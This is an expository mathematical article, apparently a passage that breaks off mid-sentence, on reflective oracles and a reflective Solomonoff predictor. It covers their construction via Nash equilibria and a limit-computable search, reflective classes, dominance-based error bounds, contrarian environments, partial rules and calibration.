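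The oracle replies 1 to query $i$ with probability $x_i$, the probability that the query's main player chooses 1. Choosing 0 gives this player a payoff of $p_i$, and choosing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that $T_i$ outputs 1 with this oracle. The player's equilibrium conditions are therefore exactly the reflection conditions: the player chooses 1 if that probability is above $p_i$, chooses 0 if it is below $p_i$, and may mix the two if it equals $p_i$.

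The copy players are needed because a machine can make the same query several times and get independent replies. The probability that the machine outputs 1 may then include a term such as $x_1^2$. One player's single choice can't produce this term in a payoff, but the choices of two players who independently choose 1 with probability $x_1$ can. Copy players also stand in for the main player when a machine queries the oracle about itself, so that the main player's payoff for choosing 1 doesn't depend on that player's own strategy.

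The auxiliary players force each copy player to use the same probability as the main player. The copy player earns 1 for matching the auxiliary player and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player earns 1 if it matches the main player and the copy player does not, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability $x$ and the copy player chooses 1 with probability $c$. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is then $c(1-x)$ from choosing 0 and $(1-c)x$ from choosing 1. If $c$ were greater than $x$, the auxiliary player would always choose 0, and so would the copy player. But then $c$ would be 0, which can't be greater than $x$. If $c$ were less than $x$, the same reasoning would give $c = 1$, which is also impossible, so $c = x$ at every equilibrium.

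For the liar machine, $n = 1$ and $B = 1$, so the game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0, and for choosing 1 it gets 1 if the copy player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. At the only equilibrium, all three players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the oracle replies 1 with probability 1/2. For the machine from the previous section that queries the oracle about itself ten times, the game has 21 players, and the main player chooses 1 with probability $2^{-1/10}$.

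Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find or at least approximate consistent replies for such a set. (Conversely, agents that choose actions by consulting a reflective oracle play Nash equilibria.) But a predictor that considers all machines needs replies to infinitely many queries, and no finite game covers them all.

### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

The fixed-point proof gives little indication of how hard a full reflective oracle is to compute. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which puts it low in the arithmetical hierarchy, a ranking of uncomputable problems by difficulty. Wyeth and colleagues recall that the completed probabilities had looked as if they might lie outside this hierarchy. Fallenstein sketched the proof of limit-computability and Leike developed it, according to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric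 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

One algorithm for approximating a reflective oracle builds a table of replies that covers more and more queries with increasing precision, and it backtracks when a table turns out to be inconsistent. A program can list all queries in some order. A $k$-partial oracle is a table that gives each of the first $k$ queries a reply probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The number of these tables is finite for each $k$. There are three for $k = 1$, with the values 0, 1/2 and 1, and about $10^{30}$ for $k = 10$.

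To check a $k$-partial oracle, the algorithm runs the machines in the first $k$ queries for up to $k$ steps each. When a machine makes a query whose value in the table is $v$, it receives the reply 1 with probability $v - 2^{-k}$ and the reply 0 with probability $1 - v - 2^{-k}$, with negative values counting as 0. Otherwise, it stops without output. It also stops without output if it makes a query that isn't in the table or runs out of steps. The algorithm goes through every combination of coin flips and replies, which takes finite time, and adds up the probability of each output.

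These totals are lower bounds on the true output probabilities, because stopping a machine early can only lose output. The table's value for a query with threshold $p$ must be 1 if the lower bound for output 1 is above $p$, and 0 if the lower bound for output 0 is above $1-p$. Wyeth and colleagues add finite checks to ensure that each machine and input has a single cutoff and that the cutoffs for different symbols sum to 1.

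Suppose that, with $k = 10$, the liar machine's query has the value $v$ in the table and the machine finishes within ten steps. The lower bounds are then $1 - v - 2^{-10}$ for output 1 and $v - 2^{-10}$ for output 0, and the check rejects every value except 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024.

A $(k+1)$-partial oracle extends a $k$-partial one if no existing value changes by more than $2^{-(k+1)}$. In the liar example, the only extension of 511/1024 that passes the next check is 1023/2048, followed by 2047/4096, and so on towards 1/2. In general, all later changes to a value in a $k$-partial oracle add up to at most

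$$2^{-(k+1)} + 2^{-(k+2)} + \cdots = 2^{-k}$$

The check therefore subtracts $2^{-k}$ from the probability of each reply. The 2016 paper subtracted only half as much, which doesn't cover all the later changes. Wyeth and colleagues correct this in their version.

The search begins with a 1-partial oracle that passes the check and repeatedly extends it to one that also passes, backtracking when no extension does. It never runs out of options, because a reflective oracle exists, and rounding that oracle's replies to the nearest multiple of $2^{-k}$ for each $k$ gives an infinite sequence of partial oracles, each of which passes the check and extends the previous one. Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, unlike the fixed-point proof, which they say relies on the axiom of choice. But they still use the fixed-point proof to show that the search never gets stuck.

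The search eventually settles on a fixed choice at every level. There are only finitely many 1-partial oracles. The search abandons one only after exhausting all its extensions and never returns to it, so its first-level choice changes only finitely many times. Once that choice is final, the same argument applies to the second level, and then to each later level.

The values in the final chain of tables converge to the replies of an oracle. This oracle is reflective because the lower bounds rise towards the true output probabilities as $k$ grows. If a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the lower bound eventually exceeds $p$, and from then on every table in the chain must have the value 1 for that query.

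### What the search can and cannot tell us

The search is an anytime procedure whose answer to any given query eventually becomes as accurate as we like. We don't know how long that takes, because the current table may still turn out to be a dead end. The search is also far too slow for practical use because there are so many possible tables, and efficient approximation is a separate problem.

No better algorithm could provide a computable error bound for every query. Suppose a program could calculate how long to run the search to get within 1/3 of the final reply probability. Consider a machine that uses this program to estimate the reply probability for the query about itself at threshold 1/2, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The machine always halts with the same output, so the final reply must match that output. But if the machine outputs 1, the final reply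 is 1, so the estimate was at least 2/3 and the machine should have output 0. If it outputs 0, the final reply is 0, so the estimate was at most 1/3 and it should have output 1. The same argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable.

Leike and colleagues use limit-computability to prove that no single machine can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle. Such a machine would also work with the limit-computable oracle. A machine that can decide halting can compute any limit-computable number to a given precision, because it can determine whether an approximation will ever move far from its current value. We could then build a machine that computes the oracle's reply about that machine and outputs the opposite, which leads to the same contradiction.

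Limit-computability alone doesn't prove that a particular oracle is weaker than a halting oracle, because the halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can first output "loops" and change its answer to "halts" if the machine halts. A comment on the forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* gives a sharper bound. It says that some reflective oracle is "low", meaning that the halting problem for machines that use it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low oracle can't decide ordinary halting, because the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle is strictly harder than the ordinary one.

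The bound comes from the low basis theorem, which states that every infinite computable binary tree has a low infinite path. The comment doesn't spell out the proof for reflective oracles, but the partial oracles form a suitable tree. Each has finitely many extensions, and a program can check which of them pass. (Giving a table's values bit by bit makes the tree binary.)

### How reflective oracles differ

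The search can converge to different oracles depending on the order in which it tries extensions. That order determines, for example, the completed probability of a machine that loops without making any queries.

Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable. To construct one, Wyeth and colleagues take a machine that never halts and choose any probability measure $\mu$. They set the machine's cutoff after each history to the probability $\mu$ gives to the next bit being 1, and hold the oracle's replies about this machine constant. The fixed-point proof still works for all the other replies, so there is a reflective oracle with these fixed replies, and $\mu$ is computable given that oracle. If $\mu$ is not limit-computable, the oracle can't be either, since a program that approximated the oracle could be used to approximate $\mu$.

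The reflective class of a reflective oracle is the set of all measures obtained by completing machines with that oracle. Every reflective class contains all the computable measures. If $\nu$ is computable, a machine can estimate the ratio $\nu(x1)/\nu(x)$ after each history $x$ and output 1 with that probability. If $\nu(x) = 0$, the machine may never halt, and the oracle then assigns some arbitrary probability to the next bit. This doesn't affect the measure, because $\nu$ already gives $x$ probability 0.

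Every reflective class also contains measures that are not computable. One such measure is the completion of a machine that, after a history of $n$ bits, runs the $n$th ordinary program and outputs that program's bit. If the program outputs a bit, the measure gives that bit probability 1. If the measure were computable, some ordinary program could estimate the probability the measure gives to that program outputting 1, then output the less likely bit. This would contradict the measure giving probability 1 to the program's actual output.

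If the oracle is limit-computable, so is every measure in its reflective class, because the binary search for a cutoff uses only the oracle's replies. But the class doesn't contain all limit-computable measures. With a halting oracle, we can compute a stream by choosing the $n$th bit so that the $n$th machine's completed distribution gives it probability at most 2/3. No machine's completed distribution then gives the whole stream probability 1. The measure that does is limit-computable, because the stream can be computed with a halting oracle, but it is outside the class.

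The non-computable measure in the example above depends on the oracle, because different oracles can assign different probabilities to programs that loop. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any non-computable measure belongs to the reflective class of every oracle.

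## Solomonoff induction built on a reflective oracle

Solomonoff's method, applied to a reflective class, averages all the measures in the class and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The resulting predictor can handle worlds that contain it only if it dominates the class and belongs to it. Fallenstein and colleagues raised the possibility of such a predictor at the end of their game theory paper. The construction that Fallenstein and colleagues presented in July 2015 works for any prior weights a machine can compute. A later construction by Wyeth and colleagues also covers Solomonoff's usual weights, which a machine can only approximate from below.

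### Drawing a hypothesis and testing it

In the 2015 construction, a hypothesis is a probabilistic oracle machine $T$ that reads the bits so far and outputs the next one. Since $T$ may loop forever, the predictor replaces it with a machine $N$ that always halts and outputs each bit with $T$'s completed probability. Let $N(b \mid x)$ be the probability that $N$ outputs the bit $b$ after the string $x$, and let $N(x)$ be the probability that $N$ generates $x$ bit by bit.

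After observing $x$, the predictor does the following:

1. Draw a machine $T$ at random, with probability equal to its prior weight $w_T$, and construct $N$ from it.
2. Accept $N$ with probability $N(x)$. Otherwise, return to step 1.
3. Run $N$ on $x$ and output the resulting bit.

The predictor can carry out step 2 without knowing $N(x)$ exactly. It can run $N$ on the empty string, then on the first bit of $x$, then on the first two bits, and so on, and accept $N$ if every output matches the next bit of $x$.

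Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a machine that always outputs 1, each with weight 1/2. After the string 11, the predictor accepts the coin with probability 1/4 when it draws it, and always accepts the constant machine when it draws that. In each round, it therefore draws and accepts the coin with probability 1/8 and the constant machine with probability 1/2. It finally accepts the constant machine with probability 4/5, so the next bit is 1 with probability $4/5 + 1/5 \times 1/2 = 0.9$. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast.

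This agreement holds in general. Let $m(x)$ be the sum of $w_T N(x)$ over all machines, which is the probability that a round ends in acceptance. The probability that a round accepts some machine and outputs $b$ is the sum of $w_T N(x) N(b \mid x)$, which equals $m(xb)$. Any number of rejected rounds may come first, so the probability that the predictor outputs $b$ is

$$m(xb)\left[1 + (1-m(x)) + (1-m(x))^2 + \cdots\right] = \frac{m(xb)}{m(x)}$$

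The right-hand side is the Bayesian forecast. The predictor halts with probability 1, because the fair coin is among the hypotheses and gives every string of $n$ bits probability $2^{-n}$. It takes $1/m(x)$ rounds on average, which can be enormous for a long string.

Every step uses only ordinary computation, coin flips and oracle queries. The predictor is therefore an oracle machine that takes a string and outputs the next bit, so it can draw its own code in step 1. This causes no infinite regress, because the machine $N$ queries the oracle about the predictor instead of running it. Since the predictor halts with probability 1, completion doesn't change its forecasts, so they form a measure in the reflective class.

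An earlier design used multi-bit oracles, which answer queries about whole strings. In *Multibit reflective oracles*, the prior is a machine that draws another machine at random and runs it forever. Queries about this machine give the prior probability of any string, and the ratio of two such probabilities gives a forecast. According to the post, one can construct a multi-bit oracle from a single-bit one using three tricks, so the two kinds are equally powerful. The multi-bit kind was attractive only because it made the prior easier to define, and it lost that advantage once hypotheses output one bit at a time.

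### Why the usual weights break rejection sampling

The draw-and-test method (rejection sampling) needs a way to draw machines with the right probabilities. This is easy if a machine's weight depends on the length of its code. But Solomonoff induction usually gives a measure $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of its shortest description. A search for short descriptions may always find a shorter one later, so a machine can approximate these weights from below but can't compute how close its approximation is. The weights also sum to less than 1, by an unknown amount.

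A machine can still try to draw hypotheses with these weights. It picks a random point between 0 and 1 and starts covering that range with intervals. Whenever its estimate of a hypothesis's weight rises, it adds an interval as long as the increase, labeled with the hypothesis. It stops when an interval covers the random point. If the weights sum to $1-\delta$, then with probability $\delta$ no interval ever covers the point, and the machine runs forever. It can't safely give up and draw again, because a later interval might still cover the point.

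Each round of rejection sampling would then have probability $\delta$ of never ending, and the predictor would output $b$ with probability

$$\frac{m(xb)}{m(x) + \delta}$$

As the data grow, $m(x)$ usually becomes tiny compared with $\delta$. If $\delta = 0.1$ and $m(x) = 2^{-20}$, the predictor outputs a bit only about once in 100,000 attempts. The oracle would still complete its forecasts, but those forecasts could take almost any value, whatever the data.

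Calculating $m(xb)/m(x)$ directly doesn't work either, because both numbers can now be approximated only from below, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. Wyeth and colleagues say it is not known whether any oracle machine outputs bits with these probabilities, so there may be no machine for the oracle to complete. This problem doesn't arise if the weights sum to 1. Once the estimates add up to 0.999, for example, no weight can rise by more than 0.001, so a machine can compute all the weights to any precision.

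Weights based on code length are not much worse than the usual ones. If a program $p$ prints the code of $T$, then a machine can contain $p$, run it to obtain $T$, and output bits with $T$'s completed probabilities. The machine's code consists of the bits of $p$, about $2\log_2 |p|$ bits to mark where $p$ ends, and a constant number of other bits. If $p$ is 50 bits long, marking its end takes about 11 bits. Weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ avoid this overhead, and up to a constant factor they are at least as large as any other weights that a machine can approximate from below.

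### A predictor that divides by its own forecasts

The solution is to replace the denominator $m(x)$ with a number the oracle can provide. In 2016, Leike and colleagues divided by the completed probability of the mixture itself. Wyeth and colleagues turned this idea into an explicit machine, $Q$, which they define for strategies in games. Kusum uses $Q$ to predict streams of bits.

Let $m(x)$ now be the sum of $2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)$ over all measures $\nu$ in the reflective class, and let $\xi$ be the completion of $Q$. On input $x$, the machine $Q$ does the following:

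1. Obtain its own source code by quining.
2. Query the oracle about $Q$ on each history shorter than $x$, and multiply the completed probabilities of the bits in $x$ to find $\xi(x)$ to any precision.
3. Approximate $m(x0)/\xi(x)$ and $m(x1)/\xi(x)$ from below, and use labeled intervals to output 0 and 1 with these probabilities.

The definition isn't circular, because $\xi(x)$ depends only on $Q$'s completed forecasts for histories shorter than $x$. For the empty history, the denominator is 1. $Q$ never runs itself, since the oracle queries in step 2 need only $Q$'s code.

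Step 3 is possible because the approximations to the numerators can only rise and the oracle gives the denominator to any precision. Approximating the numerators is complicated because many machines have the same completion, and $m(x)$ counts each measure only once. As Kusum explains, $Q$ can confirm that two measures differ by finding a string to which they give different probabilities. It can therefore find finite sets of distinct measures, and the weighted sum over any such set is a lower bound on $m(x)$.

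The probabilities in step 3 must not add up to more than 1. Since they add up to $m(x)/\xi(x)$, this requires $\xi(x) \geq m(x)$. The inequality holds for the empty string, because $\xi$ gives it probability 1 and the weights sum to at most 1. Now suppose it holds for some string $x$. Then $Q$ outputs $b$ after $x$ with probability $m(xb)/\xi(x)$, and completion can only increase this probability. Therefore, for every $\nu$ in the class,

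$$\begin{aligned}
\xi(xb) &= \xi(x)\,\xi(b \mid x) \\
&\geq \xi(x) \cdot \frac{m(xb)}{\xi(x)} \\
&= m(xb) \\
&\geq 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(xb)
\end{aligned}$$

So the inequality also holds for $xb$, and by induction for every string. The denominator is never 0 because the fair coin is in the class, which makes $m(x)$ positive. The last line is the dominance inequality, and $\xi$ belongs to the class because it is the completion of an oracle machine. The reflective class therefore contains a measure that dominates the whole class.

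For example, suppose the weights sum to 0.8, with $m(0) = 0.3$ and $m(1) = 0.5$. On the empty history, $Q$ outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. Suppose the oracle completes these to 0.35 and 0.65. If the first bit is 1 and $m(11) = 0.4$, then $Q$ next outputs 1 with probability $0.4/0.65$, or about 0.62. The completed probability is at least as large, so $\xi(11)$ is at least $0.65 \times 0.4/0.65 = 0.4$. Dividing by 0.65 offsets the extra probability the oracle gave the first bit.

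The completed predictor is not always an exact Bayesian mixture. In the example, $m$ gives the first bit odds of 3 to 5, while $\xi$ gives it odds of 7 to 13. If the weights sum to 1, $Q$ always halts and $\xi$ equals $m$. If they sum to less than 1, the oracle's choices affect the forecasts, but dominance still holds.

With a limit-computable oracle, the forecasts of $\xi$ are limit-computable, like those of ordinary Solomonoff induction.

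### Convergence and the size of the errors

By the convergence theorem, if a measure $\mu$ in the reflective class generates the stream, the predictor's forecasts converge to the true conditional probabilities with probability 1. Fallenstein and colleagues stated this for their version. A similar theorem in *Solomonoff induction* covers Bayesian mixtures over any countable class of measures, computable or not. The proof requires only dominance, so it also applies to $\xi$ when the weights sum to less than 1.

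Dominance also limits the total error. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ bits and $x_{<t}$ for the bits before the $t$th. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

$$\log_2 \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\leq\; K(\mu)$$

Each term of the sum is the extra loss, in bits, from using the predictor's forecast instead of the true probability. Suppose that after some history the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the forecast is $q$. The expected extra loss on the next bit is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is never negative, and Pinsker's inequality says that it is at least $(2/\ln 2)(p-q)^2$ bits. Writing $p_t$ and $q_t$ for the values of $p$ and $q$ at bit $t$, and averaging over the streams that $\mu$ can generate, we get

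$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(p_t - q_t)^2\right] \;\leq\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives this bound for ordinary Solomonoff induction in computable environments. Similar results hold for other measures of error. For example, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) relates the total divergence to squared error and Hellinger error, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.

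The bound implies convergence because, if the expected total of the squared errors is finite, the total is finite with probability 1, so the individual errors shrink to 0. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses the same reasoning for several measures of error.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a 50-bit description, so that its prior weight is $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. The expected extra loss is at most 50 bits over the whole infinite stream, and the expected total squared error is at most $25 \ln 2$, or about 17.3. It follows that:

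- The expected number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is at most 1,733.
- Over the first million bits, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.0042.
- If the true hypothesis is deterministic, the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times, since each such forecast costs at least one bit.

For a deterministic stream, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong bits also have a finite sum. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bounds this sum by $K \ln 2$ for ordinary Solomonoff induction, where $K$ is the complexity of the stream. Dominance gives the same bound here, about 34.7 for a 50-bit hypothesis.

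Fallenstein and colleagues describe their theorem as convergence to "perfect predictions", which means that the forecasts approach the true probabilities. If the environment flips fair coins, a perfect forecast is always 1/2, so the predictor still can't tell how each flip will land. The theorem also doesn't determine when the errors will occur. An environment might output a million 0s and then switch to a complicated pattern, and many of the errors would then come after the switch. Since no machine can compute $K(\mu)$ in general, the predictor has no general way to calculate how much error may remain.

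### An environment that outputs the less likely bit

The hardest test of self-prediction is an environment that reads the forecast and does the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that someone could do this to a real-world predictor. Let $R$ be the code of the reflective predictor. The environment $A$ makes a single query and outputs the opposite of the reply:

$$A^O(x) = 1 - O(R, x, 1/2)$$

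$A$ outputs 0 when the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 when it is below 1/2. If the forecast is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, so $A$ may output either bit. $A$ always outputs a bit after one query, so it belongs to the reflective class.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no hypothesis for an environment that produces the stream contradicting its forecasts because, as explained earlier, dominance implies that no program can print that stream. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes such a stream as deterministic but noncomputable.

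The reflective predictor has the right hypothesis, and its forecasts must eventually equal 1/2 exactly. Whenever a forecast differs from 1/2, $A$'s next bit is certain and the predictor gave that bit a probability below 1/2, so it loses more than one bit compared with a predictor that uses $A$'s true probabilities. The expected total of these losses is at most $K(A)$ bits. If $A$ has a 50-bit description, the expected number of forecasts that differ from 1/2 is therefore less than 50. Because this expected number is finite, only finitely many forecasts differ from 1/2, with probability 1.

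As a simplified example, suppose the predictor uses rejection sampling and starts with a weight of 0.2 on $A$ and the rest on a hypothesis that always gives 1 a probability of 0.7. The table shows how its forecast changes when the first two bits are 0.

| Bits so far | Weight on $A$ | Probability that $A$ outputs 1 | Overall forecast for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
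| 00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At the start, $A$ has too little weight to bring the forecast down to 1/2. Even if $A$ is certain to output 0, the forecast is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, so $A$ does output 0. This raises the weight on $A$ to 0.45. If $A$ were now certain to output 0, the forecast would be 0.38 and $A$ would have to output 1. If $A$ were certain to output 1, the forecast would be 0.84 and $A$ would have to output 0. The only consistent possibility is that $A$ outputs 1 with probability 0.26, which makes the forecast exactly 1/2. As the weight on $A$ approaches 1, the probability that $A$ outputs 1 approaches 1/2.

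This works only if the environment uses a single query, because a binary search that ran until it ruled out 1/2 would never end if the forecast were exactly 1/2.

A contrary stream defeats any computable predictor by diagonalization, an argument that *Solomonoff induction* traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The environment $A$ also always outputs a bit with a forecast probability of at most 1/2, but it does not defeat the predictor, because it does not determine a single stream. The predictor gives any $n$-bit string that $A$ can output a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, so by dominance $A$ gives that string a probability of at most $2^{K(A)-n}$. If $K(A)$ is 50, then $A$ outputs any particular string of 1,000 bits with probability at most $2^{-950}$. To keep contradicting the predictor, $A$ therefore has to behave almost like a fair coin, which makes 1/2 the right forecast.

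The opposite kind of environment, which outputs the bit to which the predictor gives a higher probability, may have several correct forecasts. Suppose $A$ in the example is replaced with a machine that has a weight of 0.45 and outputs the oracle's reply unchanged. The forecast is then 0.84 if the machine is certain to output 1, 0.38 if it is certain to output 0, and exactly 1/2 if it outputs 1 with probability 0.26. All three forecasts are, in jessicata's words, "consistent with the fact that its output affects its environment", where "its" refers to the reflective Solomonoff inductor. The choice of oracle determines which forecast the predictor makes, and the convergence theorem holds for each of them.

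## What the reflective predictor learns from partial rules

The reflective predictor's convergence theorem assumes that a measure in the reflective class generates the entire stream. But sometimes only part of a stream follows a simple rule. For example, each even bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits come from a source outside the class. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon learn to predict the even bits. The same issue arises in classification. If a stream alternates between images of characters and their labels, a simple rule may connect each image to its label even if no simple process generates the images.

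### How ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail

Lattimore and colleagues constructed a stream of repeated bits on which the forecasts of the universal semimeasure $M$ for the even bits don't converge to certainty. The construction starts with a number $n$ and an empty string $z$, and runs the program that approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the approximate weight of $z0$ or $z1$ rises above $2^{-n}$, it appends the other bit to $z$. Each step abandons a weight of more than $2^{-n}$, and the total weight is at most 1, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps.

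When the construction ends, neither continuation of $z$ has weight above $2^{-n}$. But $z$ itself has weight at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, because a program that contains $n$ can carry out the construction and print $z$. Since $K(n)$ grows no faster than about $2\log_2 n$, for large $n$ almost all the weight of $z$ comes from programs that print nothing after it. $M$ therefore assigns probability close to 1 to the stream ending there.

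Joining such strings for suitable values of $n$ produces an infinite stream on which this happens infinitely often. Doubling every bit then gives a stream that obeys the rule. At infinitely many even positions, $M$ assigns so much probability to the stream ending that the correct bit's probability stays below a fixed number less than 1.

Rescaling the two forecasts to sum to 1 removes this problem. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 for any deterministic rule computed by a program that always halts and either predicts the next bit or abstains. Their proof relied on an unpublished theorem. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of the theorem and gave a different proof, which also shows that if the rule has a $k$-bit program, the sum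 of the squared errors is at most a constant times $k^4 2^{2k}$. They also proved that the sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite, even for repeated bits.

### A hypothesis that copies the predictor

In proving that the reflective predictor $\xi$ learns partial rules, Kusum compared $\xi$ with a hypothesis $\nu$ built from its forecasts. Let $f$ be a deterministic rule of the kind just described. The hypothesis $\nu$ gives probability 1 to each bit that $f$ predicts, and gives every other bit the same probability as $\xi$. A machine can compute the forecasts of $\xi$ using the oracle, so $\nu$ belongs to the reflective class and $\xi$ dominates it.

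Take any stream that obeys the rule, and let $S$ be the set of positions where $f$ makes a prediction. When we divide the probability that $\nu$ gives to the first $n$ bits by the probability that $\xi$ gives them, all the copied forecasts cancel. Dominance then gives

$$\frac{\nu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} = \prod_{t \in S,\; t \leq n} \frac{1}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\leq\; 2^{K(f)+C}$$

The constant $C$ covers the instructions for copying $\xi$. It depends on the predictor and the coding conventions, but not on the rule or the stream. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss on the selected bits is at most $K(f)+C$ bits.

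If $K(f)+C$ is 100, then on the selected bits the predictor gives the correct value a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and gives the wrong value a probability above 0.1 at most 657 times. The probabilities it gives to the wrong values sum to at most $100\ln 2$, or about 69. These limits hold however the other bits arise, even if someone chooses them after reading the forecasts.

Researchers in online learning use a similar technique to combine experts who sometimes abstain. Mourtada and Maillard (2017) call it the "abstention trick" in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*. In *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), each expert that abstains receives the combined forecast as its own, so abstaining experts don't affect the result.

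The argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction. Its forecasts are only limit-computable, so a hypothesis that copies them may lie outside its class. For repeated bits, $M$ cannot dominate the copying hypothesis, even with normalised forecasts. If it did, the sum of the errors would always be finite, which would contradict the result of Bauwens and Kuznetsov.

The paper illustrates the infinite sum with a forecaster who predicts each day whether the sun will rise and also receives data from an unexplained black box. For some sequences of data, the forecast probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow converges to 0, but the product of all the daily probabilities of sunrise is 0. In that sense, the forecaster is sure that the sun will eventually fail to rise. Such sequences are rare, since every computable measure gives the set of them probability 0. With the reflective predictor,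 the product is at least $2^{-K(f)-C}$, and the product from day $N$ onwards approaches 1 as $N$ grows.

A predictor can also avoid infinite sums without an oracle by treating some bits as inputs and forecasting only the others, as AIXI does with its actions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the total error is then at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant, where $k$ is the length of the rule's shortest description. But this requires deciding in advance which bits to forecast. The reflective predictor forecasts every bit and has a similar bound for every computable rule at once.

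### Rules that only limit a probability

A rule may also leave some uncertainty about the bits it covers. Suppose a sensor replaces each bit with a fair coin flip 20% of the time. Whatever the original bits are, the probability of observing a 1 is between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability measures that satisfy these bounds form what *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) calls an incomplete model, which is a convex set of measures. Convexity means that any mixture of two measures in the set is also in the set. The model doesn't specify how likely each measure is to be the true one.

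Kosoy proved that, under mild conditions, for any countable family of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every model in the family that contains the true measure. The forecaster sets prices in an imaginary betting market. Each model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is correct and the prices violate it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the gamblers as a group make no profit, which limits how much any one of them can win.

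Kusum considers models that set a lower limit $l(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$ on the probability of a 1 after each history $x$. A program must be able to compute both limits to any precision. A measure $\mu$ is compatible with the model if

$$l(x) \leq \mu(1 \mid x) \leq u(x)$$

for every history $x$ that has positive probability under $\mu$. Where the model has nothing to say, the limits are 0 and 1.

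Let $d_t$ be the distance from the reflective predictor's forecast for bit $t$ to the permitted interval, with $d_t = 0$ if the forecast is inside it. Kusum's main theorem states that for every compatible measure $\mu$,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \;\leq\; (K(l,u)+C)\ln 2$$

Here $K(l,u)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes both limits. The measure $\mu$ need not be computable or belong to the reflective class. Because the expected sum is finite, the forecasts approach the permitted intervals with probability 1.

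The proof again uses a comparison hypothesis. If the forecast $q$ is inside the interval, the hypothesis copies it. Otherwise, it uses the nearest endpoint. Call the resulting probability $r$, and let $p$ be the true probability. The expected advantage of the comparison hypothesis over the predictor on the next bit is the difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which here use natural logarithms:

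$$D(p\,\|\,q) - D(p\,\|\,r) \;\geq\; D(r\,\|\,q) \;\geq\; 2(r-q)^2 = 2d_t^2$$

The first inequality holds because $p$ is inside the interval, so $r$ lies between $p$ and $q$ or equals $p$ if $q$ is outside it. The second is Pinsker's inequality. Dominance limits the total advantage to $(K(l,u)+C)\ln 2$, which proves the theorem.

For example, suppose the permitted interval is 0.6 to 0.8, the forecast is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.7. The comparison hypothesis uses 0.6 and has an expected advantage of about 0.061. This is more than $D(0.6\,\|\,0.5) \approx 0.0201$, which is slightly more than $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

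Each forecast that misses its interval by more than $\varepsilon$ adds more than $\varepsilon^2$ to the sum of squares, so the expected number of such misses is at most $(K(l,u)+C)\ln 2/(2\varepsilon^2)$. If $K(l,u)+C$ is 100 bits, the predictor is expected to make at most about 3,470 misses larger than 0.1 over the infinite stream. For misses larger than 0.01, the limit is 100 times higher.

Kosoy's theorem applies to a wider range of models and to forecasts of the entire future, but it requires a specially built forecaster and gives no rate of convergence. Kusum's theorem shows that reflective Solomonoff induction already has this property for interval limits, and it bounds the errors.

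Setting both limits to the same number gives a rule with an exact probability. If that number is always 0 or 1 where the rule applies, the rule is deterministic and the theorem yields convergence. The theorem also covers stochastic rules, such as one where each even bit repeats the bit before it with probability 0.9. The forecast probability of a repeat then converges to 0.9 with probability 1, whatever process generates the odd bits. Lattimore and colleagues asked in 2011 whether normalised Solomonoff induction learns stochastic partial rules. Kusum answers the corresponding question for the reflective predictor, but the original question remains open. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider only deterministic rules, and they don't know whether their exponential bounds can be improved to polynomial ones.

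### Calibration on every stream

When no known rule applies, we can still ask whether the forecasts are right on average. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the bits to which it gives a roughly 30% chance of being 1 turn out to be 1. Kusum proved that the reflective predictor satisfies a form of calibration on every stream, not just with probability 1.

Let $q_t$ be the forecast probability that bit $t$ is 1. A weight function $w$ selects which forecasts to check. To check those near 0.3, we could let $w$ be 1 between 0.28 and 0.32 and fall steadily to 0 at 0.27 and 0.33. The function must be computable from approximations to $q_t$. If the total weight grows without limit, then

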